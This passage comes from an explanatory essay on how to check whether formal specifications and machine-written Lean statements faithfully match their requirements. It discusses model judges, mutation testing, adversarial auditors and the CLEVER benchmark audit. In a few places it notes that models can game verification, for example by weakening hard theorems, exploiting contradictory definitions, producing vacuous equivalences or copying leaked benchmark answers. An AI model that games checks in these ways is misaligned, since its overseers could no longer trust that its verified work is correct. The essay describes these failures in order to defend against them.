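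The rule agreed with the human majority on 54 of Aristotle's 59 translations, or 91.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it rarely accepts an unfaithful translation but rejects some faithful ones. The claim about unfaithful translations needs qualifying, because the majority found only six that compiled, and the judges accepted two of them. Six of the rule's 13 rejections were translations that didn't compile, so the judges' opinion didn't affect those results.

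The agent's results give a better idea of how many errors the judges miss. The rule accepted 131 of the agent's translations. If 3 in 70 of those were wrong, as in the expert's sample, the judges missed about 6 errors and caught 54, or roughly 90%. They also rejected about 9% of the correct translations. These rates are close to claimcheck's on Lean, and here they come from mistakes a model actually made.

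### Reviewers who disagree

A human majority isn't a perfect standard either. In the Aristotle audit, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations, but on only 70% to 75% of a harder set, the 69 compiling translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. One reviewer considered 22 of the agent's 67 rejected translations faithful, while another accepted only 8 of the 62 they scored. If all three reviewers had to approve a translation, they would have confirmed 32 of the judges' acceptances instead of 44.

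Some disagreements depend on how well the reviewer knows the library. One textbook exercise says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib assigns every square matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the Lean assumptions but doesn't contain the identity, so the theorem is false as translated. The three reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2. Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

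The majority was sometimes wrong, too. Zhang and colleagues used Lean to show that it had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One assumed that a series had a sum in the sense of Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers requires absolute convergence. The textbook didn't assume absolute convergence, so the Lean theorem leaves out series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, which converge only because positive and negative terms cancel. Both judges and two of the three reviewers had accepted this translation.

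### Judging a better translator

According to the workload table, most flags will be false alarms when the author rarely makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a further review, by Opus 5.5 with access to Lean and then by GPT-6.1 Sol, classified only 4 of them as translation errors.

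If m is the share of wrong statements the judge accepts and f is the share of right ones it rejects, the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

A judge's rejections can become nearly useless when few statements are wrong, even if the judge is as accurate as before. With m and f both at 10%, 79% of the rejections are correct when 30% of the statements are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% are wrong.

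The count of 4 is uncertain because this kind of review had missed about one in six of the errors that people found in an earlier check, and because Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the newer models' overall error rate is unknown. But the judge, GPT-5.2, was certainly inconsistent. In nine cases, it accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two were equivalent. In one case the two texts were identical, and it gave them scores of 10 and 2.

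Simple remedies helped only a little. One was to count a rejection only if another model, Claude Sonnet 5, also rejected the translation. This still caught all four errors, but it also kept 29 of the other 49 rejections that Sonnet graded. Supplying the definitions of the Mathlib terms didn't help. GPT-5.2 graded 16 older translations that people had accepted and the judges had rejected, and it accepted the same 8 with and without the definitions.

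### A reviewer before the proof

A model reviewer can also be useful before anyone has written a proof. Agents usually repair their Lean code until it compiles, which makes unfaithful statements more common. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, access to Lean's error messages raised the compilation rate by 49 percentage points, but translations that the judges rejected accounted for 22 of those points.

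*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a mathematics paper into a Lean project and has a model review the translation before the proofs are written. The system first maps passages in the paper to planned Lean declarations. Then it writes the definitions and theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Once these compile, the reviewing model reads the paper's passages, the map and the Lean code in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the draft.

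The reviewer uses a checklist to look for changes to quantifiers, variable types, assumptions and conclusions, for hidden axioms, and for definitions that represent an object in an unusual way without lemmas connecting them to the original. If any check fails, the system writes a new draft. After approval, the proving agent can add lemmas but can't change the statements. Reviewing at this point avoids wasted effort on proving the wrong theorem, and locking the statements stops the agent from weakening a theorem that is hard to prove.

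Milikić and colleagues give an example of the difference this makes. A paper on Pythagorean triples (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, with 3² + 4² = 5²) shows that a single set of three polynomials can produce all of them. Without the map and the review, the model wrote a theorem about functions that produce the triples, without stating that the functions were polynomials. Such functions always exist, because the triples can be put in a list, so the paper's result is interesting only because it uses polynomials. The reviewed version specifies polynomials, but both versions compiled. The comparison doesn't show whether the map or the reviewer made the difference, since the first draft had neither.

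The reviewer receives the paper and the code together, as a direct judge does, so it may be biased toward finding that they match. It also receives the map, where the author has already explained its choices. Milikić and colleagues didn't measure how many wrong statements the reviewer approves. In a separate test on 145 statements from the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, the system proved 81.2%, but an automatic comparison matched only 75.7% with the reference versions. Some of the others may be faithful statements that the comparison missed.

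A mistake that the reviewer misses stays in the statement, because the proving agent can't correct it. Milikić and colleagues still have an expert check the statements afterwards.

### Mistakes that author and judge share

Suppose the requirement asks for half of n, and a model writes `n / 2` for a natural number n without accounting for Lean rounding down. The describer may make the same mistake and write "half of n". The judge would see a description that matches the requirement. Hiding the requirement prevents the describer from copying it, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that the author and the describer share.

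Claimcheck's results on Lean provide little evidence about whether one model would catch another's mistakes, because fixed rules introduced the errors rather than a model. GPT-5.3 Codex's review of its own specifications is more relevant, since the model accepted about a quarter of its own failures, but the result doesn't show how many of them a different model would have caught.

A judge from another company may add less than hoped. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini accepted 1,309 of 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The researchers warn that this agreement isn't independent confirmation, and the series that both judges wrongly accepted is an example. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) also reports that a model judge missed changes of meaning in translations of logic problems.

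Studies of models in other tasks find the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are individually more accurate. Choosing a judge from a different developer should therefore help, though perhaps less as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of automatic grader and finds that they tend to be wrong about the same items. Its data can't show whether the cause is similar training, overly literal reading or something else.

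Adding more judges has a limit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, and estimate that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for n judges with correlation ρ gives the same answer:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The correlation for judges of Lean statements could be higher or lower.

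Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a generated project, this means people check some statements regardless of the judges' verdicts, including some that passed. The sample of passed statements has to be fairly large to be informative. In the example with 50 wrong statements in 1,000, about 1 in 140 passed statements is wrong, so a random sample of 50 passed statements would contain no errors about 70% of the time. Some systems also require more than a judge's opinion, such as a counterexample from an auditor or a solver's comparison of two formal versions.

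## Can a specification be tested as well as read?

Somebody still has to decide whether a model judge's opinion about a specification is right. A test can produce something easier to check, such as a wrong answer that the specification accepts. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, adapts software-testing practices to specifications because nobody can prove a specification correct. It combines automatic sanity checks with a method for writing proofs that serve as tests.

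### Four tests of one specification

Suppose that the request is for the largest number in a non-empty list, and a model writes this specification:

```lean
abbrev Pre (xs : List Nat) : Prop := xs ≠ []
abbrev Post (xs : List Nat) (m : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ m
```

`Pre` is the assumption about the input, and `Post` is the guarantee about the output m. The guarantee is too weak because m has to be at least as large as every item but doesn't have to be in the list. For [3, 1, 2], the specification accepts 4 and 1,000 as well as 3.

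The simplest test is to run the specification on inputs with known answers. Lean can evaluate `Post`, and its `#guard` command reports an error when a condition is false:

```lean
#guard decide (Post [3, 1, 2] 3)
#guard !decide (Post [3, 1, 2] 4)
```

The specification passes the check that it accepts the right answer, 3, but fails the check that it rejects 4, which exposes the fault. Tests with only right answers would have missed it. *SpecRL* (2026) uses this idea to score specifications. A language model proposes plausible wrong outputs, such as values that are off by one, and the score is the share that the specification rejects.

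Another test is to look for a wrong program that satisfies the specification. A correct program can go through the list and keep the largest number so far, which in Lean is `xs.foldl max 0`. Changing `max` to `(· + ·)` makes the program add up the numbers, so it returns 6 for [3, 1, 2] instead of 3. This program still provably meets the specification, because no item in a list of natural numbers is larger than the sum.

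A person can also choose a simple fact that ought to follow from the specification and try to prove it. A list has only one largest number, so any two outputs that satisfy `Post` should be equal. Here the proof fails, because 3 and 4 both satisfy it. Suppose that the author adds the missing clause:

```lean
abbrev Post (xs : List Nat) (m : Nat) : Prop :=
  m ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ m
```

If m and n both satisfy this version, then m ≤ n because m is in the list, and n ≤ m because n is in the list, so m = n. Deriving known equivalents of the Riemann hypothesis from the Lean proof was a test of the same kind. The choice of fact matters, because some facts follow from both versions, such as "the output is at least as large as the first item", and proving them does not distinguish the two.

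The remaining test checks that all the assumptions can hold together, and one example is enough to show that they can. The list [3] satisfies `Pre`. If the author had also assumed that the list has fewer than one item, no input would satisfy both assumptions, and every program would comply. A reviewer can run this test without knowing the request, but it finds only contradictions. An example in *SpecRL* requires an array with more than one element. Many arrays meet that condition, so it passes this test, but it excludes one-element arrays, which the request here allows. Checking the condition against a known answer for [5] would expose the mistake.

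| Test | What a person supplies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run known examples | Right and wrong answers | Faults that affect only other inputs |
| Search for a wrong program | A judgment that the program is wrong | Wrong programs that nobody tries |
| Prove a simple fact | The fact | Faults that leave the fact true |
| Check the assumptions together | Nothing | Assumptions that are possible but unwanted |

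### Making a statement runnable

Lean can run `Post` because a list has finitely many items, but many specifications can't run as written. A specification of the least common multiple of a list, for example, might say that m is a positive common multiple and that no other is smaller:

```lean
∀ k, 0 < k → (∀ x ∈ xs, x ∣ k) → m ≤ k
```

Running this would mean trying every positive whole number k. Earlier systems turned each test case into a theorem and tried to prove it. When they found no proof, they left the case unresolved or used a model to judge it.

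*AuXSpec* describes a way around this. It pairs the declarative postcondition, which describes a correct answer, with an executable one that a computer can finish checking. In this example the executable version needs to try only the values of k below m:

```lean
∀ k < m, 0 < k → ¬ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ∣ k
```

This loses nothing, because any k that is m or more satisfies m ≤ k. Once somebody has proved the theorem that the two versions agree on every valid input, testing the executable version also tests the declarative one. If the author had written `k < m - 1` by mistake, the proof attempt would run into a counterexample, such as the list [1] with m = 2, which only the executable version accepts.

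The researchers had language models write such files for 3,037 programming problems from the website LeetCode. In 35.5% of them, Lean could run the declarative postcondition without a separate version. The test cases existed before the specifications. Correct answers came from existing solutions, and models proposed invalid inputs and wrong answers that a carelessly written specification might accept.

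Agents then tried to prove that the two versions agree for each of the 3,037 problems. They found faulty statements in 31 problems, all of which had passed the tests and the model judges. In 19 of these, the fault was in the declarative postcondition, which the tests never run directly.

### What reading and proving found

One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, reviewed 300 of the problems without consulting a model. The reviewer compared each part of the file with the problem description, and could record an error only by supplying a test case that exposed it and a corrected file. Some of the errors were in the programs. Between them, the review and the proof attempts found 14 problems with errors in their specifications:

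| Found by | Problems |
|---|---|
| Review only | 9 |
| Review and proof attempts | 3 |
| Proof attempts only | 2 |

The proofs missed nine errors because the equivalence theorem compares two formal versions with each other, not with the request. If both leave out the same condition, the theorem is still true. The fixed test cases had missed these errors too.

One of the two errors that the reviewer missed was in a formula of this form:

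```lean
∀ i, i < n → A i ↔ B i
```

Lean parses this as `(i < n → A i) ↔ B i`, although most readers would take it to mean that, for every i below n, `A i` holds exactly when `B i` does. When i is n or more, the left side is automatically true, so `B i` must be true too. In this problem, that made the postcondition reject every output. The other error was comparing distances as floating-point numbers. Lean's logic treats floating-point arithmetic as opaque, so nobody could prove or refute the theorem.

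These counts suggest a way to estimate how many errors both methods missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Here the review found 12 errors and the proof attempts found 5, with 3 in common. If there were N errors in all, the proof attempts found 5/N of them. If the two methods were independent, the proof attempts should also have found about that share of the reviewer's 12:

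3/12 = 5/N, so N = 12 × 5 / 3 = 20

That would leave about 6 errors unfound. *AuXSpec* makes no such estimate, and the numbers are too small to support one. The estimate would have been 30 errors in total with an overlap of 2, and 15 with an overlap of 4. A 95% confidence interval for a rate of 3 in 12 runs from about 5% to 57%, which is compatible with anywhere from zero to more than 70 unfound errors.

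The methods also weren't independent. A proof of equivalence can't detect an omission that both formal versions share, so the two methods tend to find different errors. This reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Errors that are easy for both methods to find increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Neither method can find an error that the reviewer is bound to misread and both formal versions share, so the calculation can't account for it.

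In a separate review, two people checked 100 specifications that the project's trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted. They confirmed 90. The other ten each lacked at least one condition on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer. Random tests against the reference versions had missed these errors because random inputs rarely reach the limits those conditions would set. The missing conditions make the specification too strict, so a failed proof may expose them.

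### Searching for wrong programs

A computer can do part of the search for wrong programs by making small changes to a correct one, such as replacing `max` with `+`. Programmers call this mutation testing and each altered program a mutant. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) presents a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs and reports the mutants that still verify. Amaral and Mendes ran it on 794 programs and examined some of the surviving mutants by hand. In that subset they found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

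A surviving mutant doesn't always mean the specification is weak. The change may have no effect on the result, or may affect something the specification rightly leaves open. A person therefore has to look at the survivors.

A program can also pass verification without showing that its author understood the requirement. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent writes eligibility rules in Dafny and another implements them. Some implementations simply call the first agent's rules, so they verify even if the second agent would have read the requirement differently. The main agreement figure excludes these implementations, and a separate test uses mutants to check whether the rules are strict enough.

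In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used both mutants and auditors to build specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects and for a second, harder set. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib set an axis range that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point, and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would satisfy the specification, just as 1,000 satisfied the first version of `Post`.

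For each issue, the corrected program had to satisfy the specification and the original faulty program had to fail it. Ma and colleagues also generated 25,457 mutants. The verifier rejected 25,163 and accepted 211, leaving 83 with neither verdict. Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject at least 80% of its mutants, because demanding 100% would favour specifications that dictate one way of writing the code.

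### Four auditors

Mutants differ from the correct program by one small edit, while a determined author can write a completely different wrong program. Ma and colleagues therefore gave language models four adversarial roles:

| Role | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | A step where the verified program differs from the real Python fix |
| Strength | A wrong program that satisfies the specification |
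| Faithfulness | A situation where the specification and the issue disagree |
| Disclosure | Hints in the specification that reveal the fix |

The disclosure role exists because the specifications are part of a benchmark, and a model taking the test could otherwise copy the answer. The auditors worked separately from the agents that wrote the specifications and did not see the real fix.

A strength auditor has to submit a program, and the researchers run the verifier on it. If the program fails to verify, the attack fails regardless of the auditor's report, so a model can't get a specification rejected with a convincing but mistaken argument. If it verifies, anyone can repeat the run. Someone still has to read the issue to decide whether the program is wrong. A failed attack shows only that this auditor found nothing.

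The researchers also checked fidelity claims against the repository and disclosure claims against the real fix. They describe no comparable check for the faithfulness auditor, whose evidence is a disagreement with an English bug report. They call the auditor's role the hardest of the four.

### Why the released set looks almost perfect

In the final records, the faithfulness auditor found no problem in any of 3,002 specifications, and the strength auditor broke only two. (There are far more specifications than issues because each issue has specifications in several languages.) We can infer little from these figures about how often the authoring agents made mistakes. Whenever an attack succeeded during construction, the specification went back for revision and the attack became a permanent test case, and only specifications that survived could enter the released set. The figures are also weak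 evidence that the auditors were good at finding faults, since an auditor that never noticed anything would also have reported almost none.

To test whether the auditors could detect errors, Ma and colleagues used specifications that had not been through this process. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 an issue and its repository and asked for a specification. Three auditors then voted on the result. With Nagini, a verifier for Python, the auditors rejected 49% to 52% of the specifications in each of four runs. Ma and colleagues report 54% for the same setting in their main results and don't explain the difference. In two Lean-based languages, the auditors rejected about 40%.

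When the model also had to fix the issue, the auditors rejected 63.6% of its 2,000 specifications. A stronger model did this auditing, so stricter judging may explain part of the increase.

The auditors judged the specifications without seeing the model's fixes. The fix failed the project's hidden tests in 22.3% of the cases where they had rejected the specification, and in 2.1% of the cases where they had accepted it. Their verdicts therefore help predict whether a fix will fail, although difficult issues could lead to both poor specifications and poor fixes. The auditors also rejected the specification in 58% of the cases where the fix succeeded.

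Most rejected specifications described too little of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean coverage of that behaviour, a narrower sense than agreement in meaning. In the four Nagini runs, 1,002 of 1,997 specifications failed at least one of five criteria, and 559 of those failed on faithfulness alone. These 559 described the functions they covered acceptably but left out others that the issue also concerned.

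Mutation testing can't find this fault, because it alters only the functions that the specification describes. A proof that the described functions are correct can't find it either. A reviewer has to work from the request, as in the bank transfer example.

### Four questions for a solver

Some requirements describe a machine's permitted states instead of a program's output. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested a tool called VERIMED on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. A language model translates each requirement into logic, usually in the form P ⇒ Q. For example, if a dose is in progress and its volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm must be on. The requirements share a set of background facts, C, such as that flow rates are never negative.

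The tool then asks an SMT solver to find a state of the machine that satisfies each of four combinations:

| Query | Combination | If no such state exists |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | C and all the requirements | The requirements contradict one another |
| Vacuousness | C and P | The requirement never applies |
| Violatability | C, P and not Q | The background facts already guarantee the requirement |
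| Redundancy | C, all the other requirements, P and not Q | The other requirements already guarantee it |

The 64 requirements were consistent, and every conditional one could apply. The solver flagged two as redundant. One requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in a vein falls below a lower limit. The model had translated another requirement, that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg away from that limit, as a fact that is always true, so the alarm condition could never occur. Hall and Eiers treat such a flag as a reason to inspect both requirements. Here the translation may have confused what the machine should maintain with what is always true, because the alarm requirement assumes that the pressure can fall below the limit.

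The four queries can also miss a direct conflict. Suppose one requirement is that the alarm be on below 33°C and another is that it be off below 33°C. Both hold in any state at 33°C or above, so the set is consistent. Each requirement can apply on its own, can be violated, and isn't implied by the other, so none of the four queries detects a problem. A fifth query would expose the conflict by checking whether each condition P can occur while *all* the requirements hold.

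Consistency is a weak test in practice too. Hall and Eiers planted one fault at a time in the 64 requirements, and every altered set remained consistent. One fault reversed what the machine should do when the dialysis fluid is too cold. The tool detected 63 of the 64 faults by comparing the altered formula with the original. It missed the other because the variables available to it couldn't express the difference. A team reviewing a new specification has no correct original to compare it with.

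A more useful check for new requirements is to translate the same sentence several times. Hall and Eiers made five translations of each requirement and used the solver to check whether they were equivalent. For 12 of the 64 requirements, they were not. Two requirements set limits for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed about how to treat a rate of exactly 200. The solver produced that value as an example, which gives an engineer a much clearer question to answer than a general warning about ambiguity would. After a model reworded the 12 requirements, the translations of each one agreed, but this shows only that the new wording is clear. An engineer still has to decide whether it puts 200 in the right range.

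### What a round trip preserves

Hall and Eiers also translated all 64 formulas back into English and then into logic again. Every new formula was equivalent to the one it came from. This sounds like strong evidence that the translations were right, but a mistake in the original translation can survive the whole trip:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The alarm sounds if the volume exceeds 400 mL |
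| Formula | volume ≥ 400 ⇒ alarm |
| Back in English | The alarm sounds if the volume is 400 mL or more |
| New formula | volume ≥ 400 ⇒ alarm |

The formulas match, but the original requirement doesn't ask for an alarm at exactly 400 mL. The solver can't detect this difference because it isn't given the original sentence. A tool such as claimcheck would compare the English description with the requirement and might detect the change. Hall and Eiers measured the similarity of the English texts, which averaged 96.2%, but a general similarity score can be high even when one important word has changed.

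They repeated the exercise with 144 requirements for a pump that delivers painkillers. At first 135 formulas passed the round trip, and after one round of repairs all 144 did. As with the released SWE-PROOF specifications, the perfect score is partly a result of the repair procedure.

Hall and Eiers acknowledge that their checks don't measure faithfulness directly and that their logic describes only the machine's current state. The requirement "The blood pump stops and remains stopped" therefore becomes a condition on a single moment. A round trip can reproduce that condition exactly and still omit the requirement that the pump stay off.

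## Write the trusted base by hand, or audit the machine's version?

Tests, solvers and model judges can check a specification no matter who wrote it, but a team still has to decide who writes it. A person can write the definitions and main statements and leave the program and proof to a model, or the model can write everything and a person can audit the definitions and statements. The two can also share the writing.

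### The case for writing it yourself

Writing a specification forces the author to decide what it should mean. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, the author has to decide what happens when the list is empty. The specification could forbid that input, require the answer 0, or allow any answer. A reviewer given a specification that requires 0 may approve it without noticing that there was a choice. One stated aim of Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of conjectures stated in Lean, is to clarify exactly what the conjectures mean.

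A handwritten specification also gives Comparator an independent statement to check the machine's proof against, so the machine can't make its task easier by weakening the theorem. In the forum discussion *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute (2025) describes the ideal arrangement as one in which an independent party formalizes the problem before somebody else supplies the proof.

The main objection is the effort required. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-assisted programming, describes a "specification inversion" in which the formal specification of a chaotic real-world application is often much harder and longer to write than the program. It also argues that a line of specification probably takes more thought than a line of code, because programmers normally work out what they want while coding. The essay offers no measurements, and the relative effort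 varies with the task. Four lines of Lean were enough to define a correct sort, while the program and its proof took about sixty. A payroll system with hundreds of special cases can't be specified so briefly.

A handwritten specification can be incomplete too. The same essay recommends testing general properties instead of single examples, and illustrates this with a test for a sorting function. The test checks only that the output is in order, which is the same mistake as in the first sorting specification.

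### Half of the handwritten references were faulty

*Isomorphism is not enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that people make mistakes. The paper reports an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference Lean specification written by a person. The researchers ran AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on all the problems and concluded that 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed every finding and accepted them all.

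In 48 of the 80, the mistake was in how the author had expressed the idea in Lean. The most common one, in 15 problems, was to write "and" instead of "if … then". For the largest number in a list, it could look like this:

```lean
xs ≠ [] ∧ m ∈ xs   -- the list is non-empty, and m is in it
xs ≠ [] → m ∈ xs   -- if the list is non-empty, m is in it
```

The first version is false for the empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it on every input. In another 12 problems, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from how the author intended. Most of the remaining errors were about meaning, and the most common was a misreading of the English description.

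Claude made almost none of these Lean mistakes when it wrote its own specifications from the same descriptions. The audit found faults in 10 of the 161 specifications from Claude's first run, and in two from a second run that added some general guidelines and the test cases. Most of the faults were missing constraints, which neither a reader nor a proof is likely to catch.

This comparison between people and Claude is unfair. A separate Claude agent judged Claude's specifications. The researchers inspected its work, but CLEVER's creators reviewed only the verdicts on the benchmark. The verdict on the references is more reliable. The audit counted 81 faulty problems, the 80 with a wrong reference and one with a wrong helper definition, and GPT-5.4 or Kimi also found fault with 77 of them. The references may also have been unusually error-prone. When Sosso and colleagues first tested provers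 on CLEVER, only 43 problems had an implementation, so most had no program whose failed proof could have exposed a wrong reference.

### The case for auditing

Auditing saves the time of writing the specification and lets people concentrate on meaning while the model handles Lean's syntax and conventions. Reading is also easier than writing for many people. In the temporal logic study, students made about half as many errors translating formulas into English as translating English into formulas. Someone who knows the requirement but rarely writes Lean could therefore be better at auditing a specification than writing one.

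The disadvantage is that an auditor starts from the machine's framing. It's natural to check whether each clause is right, but this won't reveal a missing clause. Several of the experiments described earlier suggest that what people see first affects their judgment. Python programmers were more confident about assertions with an inexact comment than about those with none, and students using LeanSide sometimes overlooked altered steps because the steps were green. But neither experiment compared auditing a specification with writing one, so they can't show how many more errors an auditor would miss.

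A quick precaution is to write down the requirements in plain language before reading the machine's version. They should cover unusual inputs, such as an empty list, a zero or two equal values. The auditor then looks for the clause that expresses each requirement, as in the bank transfer example. The auditor has to make some of the same decisions as someone writing the specification by hand, but doesn't have to write Lean.

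### A person's statement with a machine's definitions

A person can write only the main theorem's statement and leave the supporting definitions to the model. This is safe if the statement uses only reviewed library definitions, as in the Grothendieck project. If it uses a definition the model wrote, that definition determines part of the theorem's meaning.

For example, a number n of at least 2 is prime if no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. Suppose that a person writes this theorem and asks a model to define `isqrt`, the square root rounded down, and to prove the result. (Mathlib already has this function, but the same problem can arise with one it lacks.)

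```lean
def isqrt : Nat → Nat := sorry

theorem prime_test (n : Nat) (h : 2 ≤ n)
    (hd : ∀ d, 2 ≤ d → d ≤ isqrt n → ¬ d ∣ n) :
    Nat.Prime n := sorry
```

The model could define `isqrt n` as n. The assumption `hd` would then require that no number from 2 to n divide n, which is impossible because n divides itself. The theorem would be vacuous and very easy to prove, even though the person wrote its whole statement.

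The person can prevent this by adding a second theorem for the model to prove:

```lean
theorem isqrt_spec (n : Nat) :
    isqrt n ^ 2 ≤ n ∧ n < (isqrt n + 1) ^ 2 := sorry
```

Only one function has this property, so the model can calculate square roots by any method and the person doesn't have to read the code. The false definition fails at n = 2, because 2² is greater than 2. This approach works best when an object is hard to construct but easy to describe, like the Riemann zeta function. If a definition is simple, the description may be just as long, and the person might as well write the definition.

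Some people copy the statement into its own file only after the proof is finished. Rute recommends this to people who have used AI to solve Erdős problems, because it produces a short file that is easy to inspect and that Comparator can check. But if the model wrote the original statement, copying it doesn't make it independent.

### Two versions and a proof that they agree

Another way to share the work is for a person and a model to write separate specifications and for a machine to prove them equivalent. CLEVER uses this method to score models, in four steps:

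1. The model reads the English description and writes a specification without seeing the reference.
2. It proves that its specification is equivalent to the reference.
3. It writes a program.
4. It proves that the program satisfies the reference.

In the original evaluation, no system completed all four steps on more than one of the 161 problems. In the audit, Claude managed 59, but Sosso and colleagues argue that even this score says more about the benchmark than about Claude. They combined the results of Claude's runs, inspected them and put each problem in one of four groups:

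| Result of comparing the specifications | Problems |
|---|---|
| The two are equivalent | 65 |
| The reference or its helper definition is wrong | 81 |
| Both are defensible but they differ | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

The 13 defensible differences are a problem for scoring because the model can write a good specification and still fail. They mostly concern inputs at the edge of what the description covers. If one author requires 0 for an empty list and another allows any answer, neither contradicts a request that didn't mention empty lists. The researchers then asked Claude to specify every admissible reading of the 105 problems where its second run had not matched the reference. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote were equivalent to the reference.

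Two specifications can also pass the test without agreeing. CLEVER's equivalence theorem says that a program f satisfies the first specification on all inputs exactly when it satisfies the second on all inputs:

∀ f, (∀ x, P(f, x)) ↔ (∀ x, Q(f, x))

If no program can satisfy P and none can satisfy Q, both sides are false for every f, and the theorem is true. Here is an artificial example:

```lean
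def P (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat) : Prop :=
  f x = 2 * x ∧ (x = 0 → f x = 1)
def Q (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat) : Prop :=
  f x = x ^ 2 ∧ (x = 0 → f x = 1)
```

`P` asks for twice the input and `Q` asks for its square. At 0, both require the output to be 0 and 1 at once, so no program satisfies either, and CLEVER's theorem would treat them as equivalent. Claude proved two vacuous equivalences of this kind during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications on each input separately:

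∀ f, ∀ x, P(f, x) ↔ Q(f, x)

This version reveals the difference at x = 3, where `P` accepts only 6 and `Q` accepts only 9. Another solution is to require, for each specification, a program that satisfies it, which proves that neither specification is contradictory.

As in *AuXSpec*, a proof of equivalence can't reveal a mistake that both versions share. On one problem, GPT-5.4's first specification had the same fault as the reference, so the two were equivalent. The agent noticed the fault only when it received the test cases in a later run. On another problem, both specifications used the benchmark's faulty helper definition. A team that uses this method should have each author write their own supporting definitions, or should review any that the two share.

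These faults matter less when a team is reviewing one specification than they do in a benchmark. If the proof fails because the two authors read the request differently, the team has found a question that somebody needs to answer. Comparing specifications also exposed more faulty references. GPT-5.4 identified a fault in 72 of the 81 faulty problems when it compared specifications, but in only 41 when it tried to prove that a program satisfied the reference. It wrongly reported a fault in 8 of the 80 sound problems, and in 5 of those the two specifications were just different readings of the request.

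The proof attempts were worst at exposing references that were too weak. Claude proved a program correct for 13 of the 17 faulty problems where the type of mistake suggests a weaker specification, compared with 21 of the other 64. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but it supports the earlier argument that a failed proof is much more likely to reveal a specification that is too strong than one that is too weak.

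### A textbook translated from Rocq to Lean

If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can generate the correctness condition, and nobody has to write or audit a new specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (February 2026) describes a translation of all 1,276 statements in the interactive textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. All the figures are the company's own.

The rocq-dove tool reads each Rocq statement and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. A model writes the Lean version, and another program imports it into Rocq. The model then has to prove in Rocq that the original and imported versions are equivalent. A grader checks that the proof is valid, establishes the generated theorem and doesn't rely on unsupported assumptions.

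The hard part was defining "equivalent". Two types of data usually count as equivalent if each item can be converted into its counterpart and back without losing anything. This test doesn't work for theorems, because any two true statements pass it in a system that treats all proofs of a statement as equal. "1 = 1" would then be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct", if the compiler was correct. Rocq-dove therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. The grader also has to rule out definitions that contradict the assumptions in the Rocq text. If that text assumes that the real numbers exist without defining them, a model could define them as an empty set in Lean while keeping the assumption that there are some. It could then use the contradiction to prove any translation correct.

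The models translated 1,237 statements (97%) without human help. Six very hard statements blocked the other 33, because later statements in the book depend on earlier ones. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest.

Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years without AI, and that AI cut the human effort on the proofs by a factor of more than 350. The comparison leaves out the work of building rocq-dove, the grader and the software that ran the agents. The estimate for the proofs is also shaky. It uses a median rate from past projects of 2,558 lines of verified program per person per year. Applying that rate to the textbook's 6,000 lines gives a little over two years, close to the company's figure of 2.5. But the company's appendix describes applying it to the 215,000 lines of proof, which would give 84 years.

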